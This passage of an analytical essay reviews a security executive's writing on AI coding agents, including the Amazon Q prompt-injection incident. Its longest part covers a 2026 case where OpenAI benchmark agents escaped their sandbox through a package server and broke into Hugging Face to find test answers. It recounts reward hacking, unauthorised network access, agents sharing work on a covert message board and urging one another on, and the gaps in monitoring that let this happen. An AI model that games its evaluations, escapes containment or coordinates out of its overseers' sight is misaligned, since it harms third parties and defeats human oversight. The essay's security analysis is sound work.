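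The vendors have a point, since a developer chooses to use a stranger's file and the malicious code is there to read in the finished program. Karliner replied by asking in the interview, "are humans really equipped to be in the loop?" Coding agents often ask for a human's approval before a risky step, but that approval does little good if the person cannot see what influenced the agent. GitHub's warning suggests he was at least partly right, since it shows reviewers something they could not see before.

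He went further in a press release that The Manila Times (2025) ran, saying that AI coding assistants "must be regarded as critical infrastructure". His post supports this with a GitHub survey in which 97% of enterprise developers used such tools. Such wide use is a good reason to take flaws in the tools seriously, but it doesn't show that a country depends on them.

### The Amazon Q incident

In a programme released on 14 June 2025, Karliner also told The CyberWire that AI security had not yet had an attack like SolarWinds, but he thought it was "a matter of time". In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders hid a backdoor in a software update that thousands of organisations installed. In July 2025, an attacker got malicious instructions into an official update of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding agent.

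The attacker had proposed a change to the tool's code that told the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources, and Amazon accepted it. In *Analyzing the Amazon Q Incident Using the SAIL Framework* (2025), Karliner called this a great example of the kind of attack he had described in March. He said it was worrying because developers had installed the tool more than 950,000 times, it had wide powers on their machines, and they trusted it. He then listed risks and controls for each of SAIL's seven phases.

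Karliner wrote that the attack "could have wiped" files but did not say that it failed to do so. The OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) credits safeguards with preventing any damage. McLaughlin, of The Information, reported Amazon's statement that no customers had lost data. McLaughlin also cited a 404 Media report that the hacker wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem. Amazon's lapse was still serious, because a more determined attacker could have used the same opening.

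Karliner concludes that AI systems need controls beyond traditional application security. Yet much of what he recommends is traditional, including security review of outsiders' code, regular checks on who can change it, and alerts when permissions change. Any of these might have stopped the attack. The malicious content itself was new, because it was a paragraph of English, which a reviewer looking for dangerous code may miss.

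### Agents as a workforce

In April 2026 Karliner published two essays on companies that use large numbers of agents. Cohen and Karliner (2026) argue in *The Agent Economy* that small teams directing fleets of agents are replacing large hierarchies, and that this change also benefits attackers.

Security teams often plan around the "kill chain", a model of the stages of an attack, from finding a way in to stealing data. Cohen and Karliner argue that the chain collapses when an attacker takes over an agent already working inside the company, because there is no break-in to detect.

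Their main example is Hackerbot-Claw, a campaign in February 2026 in which an AI agent attacked the build systems of open-source projects at Microsoft, Aqua Security and elsewhere. Within 11 minutes of first running code, the agent was stealing data and widening its access. They trace the poisoned releases of Aqua's Trivy scanner in March to access that nobody had fully shut off after this campaign. This is good evidence that agents make attacks faster. But Hackerbot-Claw started outside those projects and had to break in, so it does not show the kill chain collapsing. The 35,000 attack sessions that Pillar recorded don't show this either, because they targeted AI systems exposed to the internet. Even when an agent is already inside, the attacker still has to get it to read their text, and a defender can watch for that.

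The economic evidence is thinner. They cite a Federal Reserve estimate that 78% of the American labour force works at firms adopting AI, but this counts everyone at those firms, whatever their job. They also report that HubSpot wrote 97% of its committed code with AI assistance and that Meta's output per engineer rose by 30%, citing for both figures a source titled "63 earnings calls. 0 engineering outcomes tied to AI".

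In the other essay, published in *Securing the Agentic Workforce*, Sarig and Karliner (2026) name three problems: existing security tools cannot inspect an agent's reasoning, most companies cannot stop an agent in the middle of a task, and there are too many agents for people to supervise. Their remedy is to authorise each action instead of each session, as a guardrail on the shop's ticket updates would.

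This is the most useful idea in either essay, but it does not solve a problem that Sarig and Karliner raise. They warn that an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. For instance, checking each action without considering the agent's earlier ones could miss a leak of the shop's order histories. The essay ends by describing Pillar's product, which they say can intervene in under 100 milliseconds.

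### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Karliner's most ambitious argument concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had got into its production systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well they could attack software, and had reduced their safety refusals for the test. The models worked in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was an internal server that fetched software packages. They broke through that server, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers.

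Karliner (2026) responded on 23 July in *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples*. He argues that agents are insiders because companies give them access and credentials and put them to work. A sandbox alone does not contain such an agent, since programs outside it may trust something the agent can change. He also argues that detecting an intrusion is not the same as preventing it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cleaned up, but by then the agent had taken the data it was after.

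Karliner calls the model "not malicious". OpenAI had given it the goal of scoring well, and it found an unauthorised way to do so. He therefore considers the incident the benign version of the problem. In the dangerous version, an attacker uses indirect prompt injection to give a company's agent a new goal, and the agent pursues that goal with the access it already has.

#### How his account compares with the companies' own

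His outline matches OpenAI's first announcement, but some details lack support or conflict with Hugging Face's account. He writes that the public assumed a state-sponsored attacker and that Hugging Face was "braced for a nation-state". He cites no source, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not mention a state. He also says that better records would have spared the team from having to "dig for weeks". But Hugging Face wrote that its AI tools had done in hours an analysis that usually takes days, and it learned who was responsible within about a week of disclosing the attack.

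After Karliner wrote, Hugging Face published a far longer account on 27 July (Willison, 2026). It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and Hugging Face found that customer data was untouched, according to InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox*.

A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described many agents where Karliner had described one. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used the package server as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. An internal research model drove most of the activity. Most of the agents already had the correct answers but believed the grader would require more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face even though this didn't improve their scores.

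#### Insiders and sandboxes

Karliner describes agents as insiders, which fits only part of the incident. The agents were insiders at OpenAI, which had set them to work on its own machines, but they broke into Hugging Face from outside, using leaked credentials and unknown flaws, as human hackers do.

The idea is also common among people who sell security. Sarig had written about agents as insiders on Pillar Security's blog a week earlier. OWASP called the agent "an unwitting insider threat" in its description of the June workshop that Karliner helped run. In August Kramer (2026), who runs the security company Cato Networks, wrote that agents vastly magnify insider threats because they act much faster than people.

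The argument about sandboxes has better support. In July 2026, three of his colleagues, Eilon Cohen, Dan Lisichkin and Ariel Fogel, reported seven ways in which widely used coding agents could affect the computer outside their sandboxes. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that most of the fixes were in place. Google accepted the two findings in Antigravity, one of its coding tools, as valid, but it lowered their severity because they were hard to exploit and did not patch them.

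Pillar answered that an attack needs only a developer who trusts a poisoned code repository, which it called an everyday risk with these tools. That is plausible, since developers routinely open strangers' code. The attacker must still attract the right developer and get the agent to follow the planted instructions, which may be what Google had in mind. It is unclear how often such an attack would succeed.

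The sandbox in the OpenAI case had a deliberate opening so that models could install software, so the case does not show that sandboxes are hopeless. If OpenAI had installed the packages beforehand and closed the link, the agents would have had a much harder job. OpenAI's response includes stricter isolation as well as more monitoring.

#### Detection and prevention

OpenAI's later account partly supports Karliner here, because repairing known holes was not enough to contain the agents. The company's security team closed one route on 5 July and then rebuilt the package server, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

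The same account also makes his distinction less clear. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled the July problem did not realize how important this was. The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, after the breach. If OpenAI had acted on what its staff saw in May, detection would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

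Borah (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Karliner's in the Cloud Security Alliance article *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, recommending a fixed check that inspects each action before it runs and can block it. Borah also advises companies to buy from specialist AI security vendors.

#### "Not malicious"

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, also said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, meaning that it went against the purpose of the task. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal.

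It is odd to treat an attacker's goals as the main danger when the breach involved no attacker and the goal was ordinary. Karliner's emphasis on attackers makes more sense for Pillar's customers. Their agents normally run with safety refusals on and far less computing power than OpenAI used, so hidden instructions on a web page are probably a greater risk to them than an agent that breaks into another company unprompted.

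OpenAI's report also contains some evidence for his warning. Its agents did not always distrust goals they received from other agents. When one paused over whether to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. These messages came from other agents rather than a human attacker, but they show that text from outside an agent can influence the goals it pursues.

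#### Could Pillar have prevented it?

"We think so," Karliner writes. He says that Pillar is built to control the two weak points he identifies, the package server and the code that processed datasets at Hugging Face. But he also says in the post that the exact exploits and the records of individual actions remain private, so he could not have known on 23 July whether his product would have recognised them.

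A control can sometimes stop an attack without recognising the exploit. If the package server could deliver only a fixed list of packages and contact nothing else, many attacks through it would fail, including some nobody had seen before. But a company can set such limits without buying anything from Pillar, and a flaw in the server might let an agent get around them. Pillar's claim needs testing because Karliner sells the remedy. The company could now test it by replaying the steps that OpenAI and Hugging Face have published, but no such test has turned up.

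### Wider AI risk, alignment and regulation

Karliner writes about AI risk as a security engineer. He asks what an agent can reach, who can influence it and what would stop it. None of the seven posts discusses whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, or how to train models to pursue the right goals. Alignment comes up only in passing. In the 2024 post it is one of the protections built into a model, and in the essay with Sarig it is something an agent can lose. OpenAI, by contrast, traced the July incident partly to training that had rewarded cheating.

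Karliner and Cohen write that organisations need different people, not fewer. In the 2025 interview, he said human supervision was "still much needed". He also said companies were adopting AI faster than anything he had seen in his career, while researchers were still discovering ways to attack it.

Karliner has no bylined work on AI law. Pillar's posts on California's 2024 AI safety bill (SB 1047), the US national security memorandum on AI and the delay to the EU's AI Act carry only Sarig's byline. Karliner came closest to the subject in the interview, when he asked whether developers, toolmakers or model providers should be responsible for security failures and called the matter "a work in progress".
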